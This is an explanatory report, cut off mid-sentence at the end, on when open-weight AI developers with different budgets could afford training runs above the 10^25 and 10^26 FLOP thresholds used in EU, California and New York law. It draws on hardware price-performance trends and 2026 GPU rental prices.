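# Falling compute costs and when open AI developers will cross the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds

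## What the thresholds count and who counts as an open developer

Since 2023, lawmakers have used the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train an AI model to identify which models need closer oversight. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26, which state laws in California and New York now use. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

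Recital 111 of the AI Act explains that the full range of a model's capabilities may become known only after its release, and that the amount of computation that went into the model is one rough guide to them. But Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, pointed out that no policy had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a smaller or larger number, and that no model then in use met the American threshold of 10^26. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cited estimates of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, including models that the public could use only through a company's own service.

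The thresholds are fixed numbers of operations, but the price of an operation is falling. If the price keeps falling, developers who publish their models for anyone to download will eventually be able to afford to train one above 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The timing matters to regulators because a company that sells access to a model can withdraw it or monitor how people use it, but nobody can do either once copies are in circulation. One way to estimate the date is to extend the trends in chip speed, which doubles about every 2.3 years, and the cost of computation, which halves about every 2.5 years. Any such estimate depends on what the thresholds count and whose budget is assumed.

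### Operations, speed and training compute

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, a string of digits with an exponent. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The AI Act defines the term slightly more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers (reproduced in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*). Training compute is the total number of these operations used to make a model.

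FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works, while FLOP counts the total number of operations. People often confuse the two. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary for clients, defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", but the legal threshold applies to the total number of operations, not the rate.

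The European Commission (2025) sets out how to get from one to the other in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their advertised peak speed that the chips achieve during the run. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation of a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 5.6 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take a little over three weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly eight months to reach 10^26.

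The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Chips process 8-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones, so a developer who switches to a shorter format reaches the threshold sooner with the same machines. California and New York count integer operations as well as floating-point ones.

The European count is also cumulative. It covers pre-training (the main training run on a large body of data), later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that the developer keeps private. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments and exploratory research whose only product is what the researchers learnt. It also excludes the training of the "parent" model in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A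 developer can therefore distil a model from a far larger one and still report a small figure.

Hooker complained in 2024 that policies specified FLOP so loosely that developers could exploit the gaps. The Commission's annex closes some of those gaps for Europe, but the American texts are still brief. SB 53, which the AGORA archive of AI laws reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), says only that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats that wording.

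### Estimating training compute from a model's size

Outsiders rarely know how many chip-hours a run took, but developers of open models often publish the size of the model and the amount of text it learnt from. Those two figures give a usable estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text. The factor of 6 comes from what happens to each parameter each time the model processes one token during training:

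- In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, each parameter multiplies one number and the result goes into a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP.
- In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change the model so as to reduce its error. For each layer it must calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the correction back to the layer before. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, which makes 4 FLOP.

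Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so training it on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. To reach 10^26, the developer could use ten times as many tokens, or enlarge both the model and the data by a factor of about 3.2.

The Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^25 threshold, as typical of a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. In the Commission's annex, an example model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters comes to 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

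The formula counts "active" parameters to account for mixture of experts, a design many recent open models use. These models contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. For example, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Using the full trillion in the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both. The Commission's version uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

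The formula also leaves out computation that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once, though this is small for large models at ordinary lengths. More seriously, it counts only the tokens entered into it. Developers now often follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. If a developer publishes only its pre-training tokens, the estimate misses this later compute and is a lower bound. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%, which is enough to distinguish 10^24 from 10^25 but may not settle which side of a threshold a nearby model is on.

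### Open weights and open developers

"Open" covers more than one practice. The newsletter AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* distinguishes closed models, which customers reach only through the provider's servers, from open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download. With weights alone, a user can run and adapt a model but cannot inspect its training data. Fully open-source projects release more. For example, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), comes with its training data, training code and evaluation methods, so other researchers can check and in principle repeat the work. The European Commission notes that releasing a model under a free and open-source licence in the EU's sense need not involve disclosing much about its training data.

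An open developer here is any organisation that trains a model and publishes the weights, even under a licence whose commercial restrictions would fail the EU's narrower test. The thresholds call for this wider definition because a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, whether or not its training data is public. The definition includes both volunteer projects and some of the world's richest companies, so no single crossing date applies to all of them, and it helps to group them by what they can spend.

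Large companies such as Google, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have published model weights. Strategy may matter more to them than the cost of a training run. Meta, which AI Central describes as the company most identified with open weights, released its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

Funded start-ups and laboratories depend on money from investors or donors, and a single large run can use up a large share of it. France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI are in this group. Kumar and Manning list Mistral among the newcomers that had joined OpenAI and Google DeepMind in training frontier models, so the top of the group overlaps considerably with the large companies. AI2 is a non-profit, but its permanent staff and substantial funding make it more like the developers in this group than like a university department.

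Public, academic and volunteer projects have the least to spend, and much of their budget comes as time on shared machines. A volunteer research workshop trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer. New York's law exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic AI research. Public developers can have larger budgets, though. The government of Abu Dhabi, for example, funds the research institute that made the Falcon models.

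This comparison assumes that a large company spends $100 million on one training run, a start-up or laboratory $10 million, and a public or volunteer project $1 million. These round figures are illustrative, and real budgets vary widely within each group. Each figure covers only the computation for the final training run, not salaries, data or earlier experiments. Where a project receives machine time as a grant, the figure is what that time would cost to rent.

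Dividing each threshold by each budget gives the number of operations that a dollar would have to buy:

| Illustrative developer | Budget for one run | FLOP per dollar needed for 10^25 | FLOP per dollar needed for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $100 million | 10^17 | 10^18 |
| Start-up or laboratory | $10 million | 10^18 | 10^19 |
| Public, academic or volunteer project | $1 million | 10^19 | 10^20 |

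A volunteer project can afford to pass 10^26 FLOP only when computation is a thousand times cheaper than a large company needs it to be to pass 10^25 FLOP. A start-up can afford to pass 10^25 FLOP at the same price per FLOP that lets a large company pass 10^26.

The $100 million figure has also appeared in legislation. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to models above 10^26 operations whose computation cost more than $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor first signed combined the same two thresholds, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). Under such a test, a run of 10^26 operations is no longer covered once it costs less than $100 million. The amended RAISE Act and SB 53 have no cost test in their definitions of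 a frontier model, so cheaper computation now brings more developers up to the threshold without exempting any of them.

### Available and trainable

A model above a threshold is available to open developers if someone else trained it and published the weights, and trainable by them if they could pay for the training run and carry it out themselves. For a university laboratory, these two conditions may be met many years apart.

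When one company publishes a model above a threshold, every open developer can use it the same day, whatever the price of compute. Meta did this at 10^25 FLOP with Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Adapting such a model takes far less compute than training it. By the formula above, retraining all the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion more tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of a training run at the European threshold. Lighter methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters can fit a general model to a special task within hours on one high-end chip, according to AI Central.

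The laws treat the compute used to train existing weights differently. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who starts from existing weights must count that compute, so an adapted model can exceed 10^25 FLOP even though the person who adapted it paid for almost none of it. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as whoever trained the model, or began to, and used or intended to use the necessary computing power, so downloading a frontier model does not by itself make someone a frontier developer.

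Still, a laboratory that has a model's weights has much less control than one that can train a model at that scale. If it relies on other developers' releases, it cannot choose the training data or examine it for bias and copyright problems, and it will not get the next model if the developer keeps that one closed.

Falling hardware prices directly affect what developers can train and indirectly influence which models are available. A cheaper training run makes it easier for a company to give the resulting model away, but the company may still choose not to. We can therefore use hardware trends to estimate when a run of a given size will fit a given budget, provided we start from sound figures for how much compute a dollar buys today and how fast that amount is growing.

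## Measurements of chip speed and price

Both trend figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and the hardware they run on. The 2.5-year figure for the cost of computation comes from its 2022 study of graphics cards. The 2.3-year figure for chip speed comes from its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covered chips that researchers had used to train AI models. Newer measurements show faster improvement, partly because the chips have changed and partly because the researchers measured something different. The hourly rent for an Nvidia H100, however, rose in 2026.

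### Where the 2.5 and 2.3 years come from

A GPU (graphics processing unit), designed to draw images, performs thousands of simple calculations at once. This also makes it suitable for training neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. For the 2022 study, Epoch AI merged two existing lists of GPU specifications, removed the duplicates and discarded GPUs from before 2006 because it could not verify their speeds. That left 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released between 2006 and 2021.

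Epoch then divided each GPU's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price and looked for the growth rate that best fitted the results. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year follows a steepening curve on an ordinary graph, but a straight line if the vertical axis shows its logarithm. Estimating the growth rate therefore comes down to fitting a line:

log₁₀(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + b × year

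For the 470 GPUs, the slope b is 0.122. Speed per dollar therefore grows tenfold in 1 ÷ 0.122 = 8.2 years and, since the logarithm of 2 is 0.301, doubles in 0.301 ÷ 0.122 = 2.46 years. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 2.24 to 2.72 years. It is narrow because the dataset is large, but it reflects only the uncertainty in the average rate between 2006 and 2021, not the uncertainty about whether that rate will continue.

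The estimated doubling time also depends on which GPUs go into the regression. When Epoch kept only the 57 GPUs that offered the best value in a given month, it rose to 2.95 years. For 26 GPUs that appear in well-known machine-learning papers, it fell to 2.07 years, with an interval from 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch suspected that part of this faster rate came from laboratories switching to better GPUs over time, not from faster hardware progress. It settled on about 2.5 years and judged anything below 2 or above 3 implausible. Ajeya Cotra had also assumed 2.5 years in her 2020 forecast of AI development, while earlier measurements of GPUs had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

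The 2023 report used data on 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023. Accelerators are chips for AI work, including GPUs and Google's TPUs. The chips' 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 2.6 years. Epoch calculated this interval by drawing 1,000 random samples from its own dataset, fitting a line to each, and taking the middle 90% of the results. Only 33 of the chips had usable prices. For those, operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.91 years, compared with every 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

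Combining 2.3 years for speed with 2.5 years for cost therefore mixes two different sets of chips. For training hardware, the matching figures are 2.3 years for speed and 2.1 years for cost. However, the interval around 2.1 includes 2.5, so 33 chips are too few to show that training hardware became cheaper more quickly than other GPUs.

### Inflation and the two-year write-off

The 2022 study measured speed per dollar, but a training budget has to cover a total number of operations. To convert speed per dollar into operations per dollar, Epoch assumed in 2023 that the owner writes off a chip's whole purchase price over two years of continuous use. For example, an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023. Running for two years (about 63 million seconds) at its peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, it could perform 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 2.1 × 10^18 per dollar. At 50% utilisation, it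 would perform half as many per dollar.

The write-off period affects the estimate of operations per dollar but not its growth rate. If chips last four years instead of two, every chip in the dataset yields twice as many operations per dollar, and the doubling time stays the same. But any date that a forecaster calculates from today's estimate moves earlier by one doubling time.

Epoch also adjusted old prices for inflation, which otherwise makes new chips look more expensive than they are and progress look slower. In Epoch's most recent series, the adjustment modestly raises the growth rate, from 45% to 49% a year. For chips that customers could only rent, such as TPUs, Epoch started from Google's cloud price in July 2023 and assumed that 40% of it was profit.

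### Why newer measurements are faster

Epoch AI's newer series weights chips by sales, whereas the earlier studies gave each chip model equal weight. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the total performance of all the AI chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3). This was still Epoch's headline figure in the November 2026 update of its dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026).

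Performance per dollar grew unevenly. Until mid-2024 it rose by only 6% a year, because most spending went to one generation of chips whose price hardly fell. Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200 accounted for 86% of spending in the last quarter of 2023. By the end of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 chips from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, accounted for 79%. A GB200 delivers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and a GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much. During the switch to Blackwell, average performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year.

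Twelve quarters with only one change of chip generation are weak evidence for a long-run rate. The doubling time would be about 12 years if the series ended in mid-2024, and about one year if it started then. The interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years excludes the older estimate of 2.5 years, but it comes from resampling the same 12 quarters, so it can't be used to estimate how often such a change will recur.

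In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, MIT researchers Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They found that speed doubled even faster, every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit. Epoch AI, using a broader set of chips that also runs to 2025, still estimates that 16-bit speed doubles every 2.3 years.

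Much of this gap comes from how the two groups treat tensor cores, circuits introduced by Nvidia in 2017 that multiply small grids of numbers in one step. Epoch plots tensor-core speeds as a separate series, so its trend for ordinary 16-bit speed leaves out the jump that tensor cores brought. Del Sozzo and colleagues use each chip's fastest option in a single series, reasoning that both kinds of circuit compete for space on the same chip. For chips before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware, they use the 32-bit speed.

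Their method better reflects what a buyer could do with the chips, but it spreads a one-time gain over 18 years. They credit 16-bit hardware and tensor cores with making chips roughly ten times faster. The 2007 chip in their data could perform 0.35 trillion operations per second and the 2025 chip 2,250 trillion at 16 bits, about 6,400 times as many. Removing the tenfold gain lengthens the doubling time between these two chips from 1.4 years to about 1.9. Without another invention on that scale, future progress in speed would probably be closer to the slower rate.

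Performance per dollar matters more than speed for when developers will cross the thresholds. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices rose by 14.8% a year, which offset a good part of the gain in speed. Performance per dollar grew by 41% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31% in 32-bit, which correspond to doubling times of 2.0 and 2.5 years. They used nominal dollars, so adjusting for inflation would shorten both doubling times slightly. Their 32-bit result is very close to what Epoch found in 2022, although the chips they studied are quite different. They also give Epoch's earlier rate for performance per dollar as 30% a year, a doubling time of about 2.6 years.

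| Study | Chips | Quantity | Doubling time in years (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 best-value GPUs | 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 45 accelerators, 2010–2023 | 32-bit speed | 2.3 (2.1–2.6) |
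| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 accelerators, 2010–2023 | 32-bit operations per dollar | 2.1 (1.6–2.91) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed; 32-bit speed | 1.43; 1.67 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 of the same GPUs | 16-bit speed per dollar; 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.0; 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 sales | 24 chips, weighted by spending | bit-adjusted speed per dollar | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) |

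The main estimates for the cost of computation fall between about 1.7 and 2.6 years. The speed figures of 1.43 and 1.67 years leave out the rise in chip prices, so they don't belong in budget calculations.

### Number formats

A computer stores a floating-point number in a fixed number of bits, with one for the sign, some for the exponent and the rest for the digits. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but it also allows smaller circuits and leaves less data to move, so a chip can do more operations per second. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision well. An H100's tensor cores reach about 495 trillion operations per second in Nvidia's substitute for 32-bit arithmetic, 990 trillion in 16-bit and 1,980 trillion in 8-bit.

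Since the legal thresholds don't depend on numerical precision, training in a shorter format leaves a model's FLOP count unchanged and reduces only the chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes 5.6 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic and 2.8 million in 8-bit. Moving to 8-bit training can therefore halve the cost of reaching a threshold, the same saving as two and a half years of falling prices at the rate Epoch found in 2022.

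In practice the saving is smaller, because developers keep some steps in 16 or 32 bits to stop rounding errors from building up. Epoch noted in 2023 that training often used higher precision to protect the model's accuracy. Estimates of training compute from chip-hours also have to use the chip's peak speed for the format used in training. A developer who trains in 8-bit but uses the 16-bit peak will report half the true figure.

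Epoch's spending-weighted series doesn't record this gain because it uses Total Processing Performance, a measure that also appears in American export rules. This measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 gets the same score for 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits as for 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. That makes sense for comparing hardware, since a manufacturer can't double a chip's score just by halving the length of the numbers. But applying the 1.7-year rate to a legal threshold misses the saving from switching to a shorter format.

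The adjustment also fails for Nvidia's B300, the GPU in the GB300, which has extra hardware for 4-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues list it at 14,000 trillion operations per second in 4-bit and 4,500 trillion in 8-bit, so its 4-bit score is about 55% higher even after the adjustment. Epoch puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, a chip from 2016. In 16-bit arithmetic the ratio is only about 120 to 130, so Epoch's figure appears to use the 4-bit rating. The GB300 made up more than half of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Scoring it by its 16-bit speed would cut the average performance per dollar for that quarter by nearly a fifth and lower the growth rate too. For developers who train in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, 1.7 years is therefore somewhat optimistic.

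Nvidia mixes formats more freely in its own claims. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second in 2016 to 20,000 trillion in 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the first number is for 16-bit arithmetic and the second is for 4-bit arithmetic with "sparsity", a feature that doubles the rated speed when at least half of the values in each group of four are zero. The shorter format would normally account for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two, leaving a gain of about 130 times in comparable operations. They also argue that bit lengths can't keep shrinking. Only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1 bit, so this source of cheaper operations will soon run out.

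### What the price-performance figures leave out

A chip reaches its peak speed only when data arrives as fast as the chip can process it, but memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. In Epoch's 2023 data, memory capacity and the speed at which chips read from memory each doubled about every four years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found doubling times of 3.3 to 3.4 years for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. When a chip waits for data, its utilisation falls, and the idle time costs money without adding to the FLOP count. Epoch put utilisation in machine-learning training at 20% to 70%. If the gap between memory and arithmetic widens, the number of operations a dollar buys in practice will grow more slowly than in the published trends.

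Training a large model also requires many chips that constantly exchange results. An H100 can pass data to nearby chips at 900 gigabytes per second over Nvidia's own connection, seven times as fast as over the standard connection in ordinary computers. In Epoch's 2023 dataset, a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, had the highest 32-bit speed per dollar. A volunteer project could buy many of these cards but would struggle to train a large model on them.

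Prices are the weakest part of the data. Large customers negotiate in private, and Nvidia doesn't publish a retail price for its most advanced data-centre chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop a third of their GPUs from the price analysis. Epoch AI's spending-weighted series uses one representative price per chip, except for the H100 and H200, and covers only the chip or the module that carries it. For a fuller measure, Epoch has also divided the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so that the figure includes the server and its internal connections. Neither method includes electricity, buildings or staff.

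Google's and Amazon's chips complicate the average further. Both companies design chips for their own data centres and pay a manufacturing partner to produce them, so Epoch uses the companies' procurement cost as the price. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.88 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.38 times as much. These two chips made up 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025 but 11% of the performance sold. An outside developer who rents them also pays the cloud company's margin, so Google could train an open model above a threshold for much less than a university would pay for the same computation on the same hardware.

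### Purchase prices and rents

Most start-ups and public projects rent at least some of their computing power, so the hourly rent may matter more to them than the purchase price. Rents and purchase prices have not followed the same trend. Epoch puts the purchase price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, a dollar spent on H100s at the end of 2025 bought about 25% more performance than at the start of 2023.

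Rents have swung much more. *H100 prices are melting UP*, from the newsletter Latent.Space, says that by October 2024 H100 rents were falling faster than rents for earlier chips had. Latent.Space attributed the fall to a small bubble in demand bursting. Rents reached their low after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and according to Latent.Space they climbed steeply from December 2025. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the low for one-year contracts to October 2025, at $1.70 per hour, and puts the March 2026 price at $2.35.

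Hourly rents, by contrast, fell at first. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites data from the trading platform Ornn showing that rents for the H100 and the newer B200 fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, then began to recover in April and May. The investor Tunguz found that the B200's rent on the same platform rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) puts the H100's rent at $3.28 on 7 September, up 22% in a month. iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports a similar rise in figures from the data company Silicon Data, from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August.

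Sources agree that rents rose over the whole year but disagree on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. iXBT's report on the same firm's analysis gives 143% and 54%. In Asianet Newsable's account, 143% is the top of a different range, which compares current rents with what they would have been if chips lost value steadily over six years.

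Estimates of the H100 rental price vary with the measure used, even on a single day. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed rentals, at $2.74 an hour, with the median of 36 advertised rates, at $3.53. The index covered specialist AI cloud companies and gave more weight to large rentals. Advertised rates are probably a better guide to what a small project without a contract would pay, and completed rentals a better guide for a start-up that can bargain.

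The table below converts these rents into FLOP per dollar, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which gives 1.78 × 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour. The rows mix several kinds of price, so they don't form a single time series.

| Date | Kind of price | Dollars per H100-hour | FLOP per dollar | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | 1.70 | 1.0 × 10^18 | SemiAnalysis |
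| March 2026 | One-year contract | 2.35 | 7.6 × 10^17 | SemiAnalysis |
| 7 September 2026 | Ornn hourly rent | 3.28 | 5.4 × 10^17 | 정 |
| 16 October 2026 | Completed rentals | 2.74 | 6.5 × 10^17 | EconoTimes |
| 12–18 October 2026 | Median advertised rent | 3.53 | 5.0 × 10^17 | EconoTimes |

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the amount of compute a dollar bought on a one-year contract fell by about 28%. If compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, making up that loss takes more than a year.

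Renting newer chips did little to lower the cost of compute. On 7 September the B200 cost $6.75 per hour, a little over twice as much as the H100. It is also a little over twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so a dollar bought only about 8% more operations. Buyers got 76% more performance per dollar from the GB200, which belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the B200, than from the H100. The owners of Blackwell chips were evidently keeping most of the gain when they rented them out. The H200 was even worse value for raw operations, because it cost $4.56 per hour and has the same peak speed as the H100, though its memory is larger and faster.

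An owner gets more operations per dollar if the chips stay busy. A $26,000 H100 that runs without a break for two years costs about $1.48 per hour, which gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar on the same assumptions, excluding the server, electricity and staff. The high rents of 2026 also suggest that two years is too short a working life. Asianet Newsable describes six years as the usual assumption, and even the A100, released in 2020, cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January. A four-year life would double the owner's operations per dollar, excluding those other costs.

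### The shortages of 2026

Memory became much more expensive in 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that prices had risen sixfold in a year, while Blockworks' *Friday Charts* gave a tenfold rise for DRAM, the standard type of working memory. AI accelerators carry large amounts of a faster, specialised kind of DRAM. We expect more expensive memory to raise the cost of new accelerators, and scarce memory to limit the number manufacturers can make. A shortage of electricity should also raise rents, since owners can't rent out a chip until a data centre has the power to run it.

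Direct evidence that these shortages raised rents is harder to find. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to a surge in demand for AI computing, which it says pushed up the prices of memory, data-centre space and gas turbines first and GPU rents later. If so, demand could have raised both memory prices and GPU rents without one causing the other. SemiAnalysis also reported that by early 2026, capacity available without a long contract had sold out for every type of GPU. 정 links the H100's September rise to companies turning to it when they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Tunguz noticed that jumps in the B200's rent tended to coincide with the release of major new models, which also suggests that demand drove the increases.

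iXBT notes that Ornn's rental figures don't separate the effects of hardware supply, data-centre capacity and limits on electricity. We can conclude only that demand outran the supply of installed, running chips, and that limits on memory and power probably made it harder for supply to catch up.

Rental prices were still rising in the autumn. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% on 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). The index of completed H100 rentals fell 1.8% in the week to 16 October but was still 4.6% higher than a month before. Rents could fall again as new data centres open, as they did after the earlier rush for H100s. For now, developers who rent chips pay more per operation than in late 2025, even though the chips on sale have improved.

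## From a doubling time to a date

To turn a doubling time into a date, a forecaster needs to know what a training run costs today and how much the developer can spend on it. The ratio of cost to budget determines how many times the price of computation has to halve, and the hardware trend determines how long each halving takes.

### The cost of a run today

The calculation below rests on three assumptions. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, a training run achieves 40% of that peak, and an hour on the chip costs $2. The peak speed is a manufacturer's specification, while the other two are round figures that vary from one developer to another. On these assumptions, each H100 performs

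989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per hour

A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 7 million H100-hours and costs $14 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 70 million hours and costs $140 million. A dollar buys 7.1 × 10^17 FLOP.

To finish training in 90 days, a developer would need about 3,250 H100s for 10^25 FLOP and 32,500 for 10^26. A budget of $1 million buys 500,000 H100-hours, or about 230 chips for 90 days. That yields 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a dense model with 7 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 14 times that amount, and the American threshold of 10^26 is 140 times.

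Two dollars an hour is low for a renter in autumn 2026, when completed H100 rentals cost $2.74 an hour, but it is reasonable for an owner. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay on the growth of the largest training runs, puts the full cost of an H100 training system at about $45,000 per chip, including servers, networking and other equipment. At $2 an hour, an owner would recover that cost in just over two and a half years of continuous use, before paying for electricity.

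### The waiting time for a fixed budget

Suppose a run costs C today and the price of computation halves every T years. After t years the same run will cost C × 2^(−t/T). A developer with a fixed budget B can afford it once that cost has fallen to B, which happens after

waiting time = T × log₂(C / B)

The logarithm is the number of times the price must halve. For the $1 million project and 10^25 FLOP, C / B is 14 and its logarithm is 3.8. At 2.5 years per halving, the wait is about 9.5 years.

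The table applies the formula to the three illustrative budgets. It uses Epoch AI's doubling times of 2.5 years for GPUs in general, 1.7 years for recent AI chip sales and 2.95 years for the best-value GPUs of each month.

| Budget for one run | Threshold (FLOP) | Halvings needed | Wait if price halves every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 2.95 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10^25 | 3.8 | 6.5 years | 9.5 years | 11.2 years |
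| $1 million | 10^26 | 7.1 | 12.1 years | 17.8 years | 21.0 years |
| $10 million | 10^25 | 0.5 | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |
| $10 million | 10^26 | 3.8 | 6.5 years | 9.5 years | 11.2 years |
| $100 million | 10^25 | 0 | none | none | none |
| $100 million | 10^26 | 0.5 | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |

If the cost of compute halves every 2.5 years from the end of 2026, the start-up with $10 million could afford 10^25 FLOP in early 2028 and 10^26 in mid-2036. The $1 million project would reach 10^25 in mid-2036 and 10^26 in late 2044. By then, the computation an H100 performs in an hour would have to cost about 1.4 cents.

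These are the dates when a developer could afford to start a run, so the finished model would come later. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) takes 100 days as the current length of the largest runs. It also finds that, across four generations of Nvidia chips, developers published models trained on a chip an average of ten months after it became available. Where a price series adjusts for inflation, as the one behind the 1.7-year figure does, a "fixed" budget is one that rises with inflation.

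### Why the two hardware trends don't multiply

The 2.3-year trend in chip speed and the 2.5-year trend in the cost of computation are not separate improvements that can be multiplied together. Multiplying them would imply that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 1.2 years, and that the $1 million project would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 8.5 years instead of 17.8.

This counts the same progress twice, because faster chips are the main reason that a dollar buys more computation. For someone who buys a chip and uses it until it wears out,

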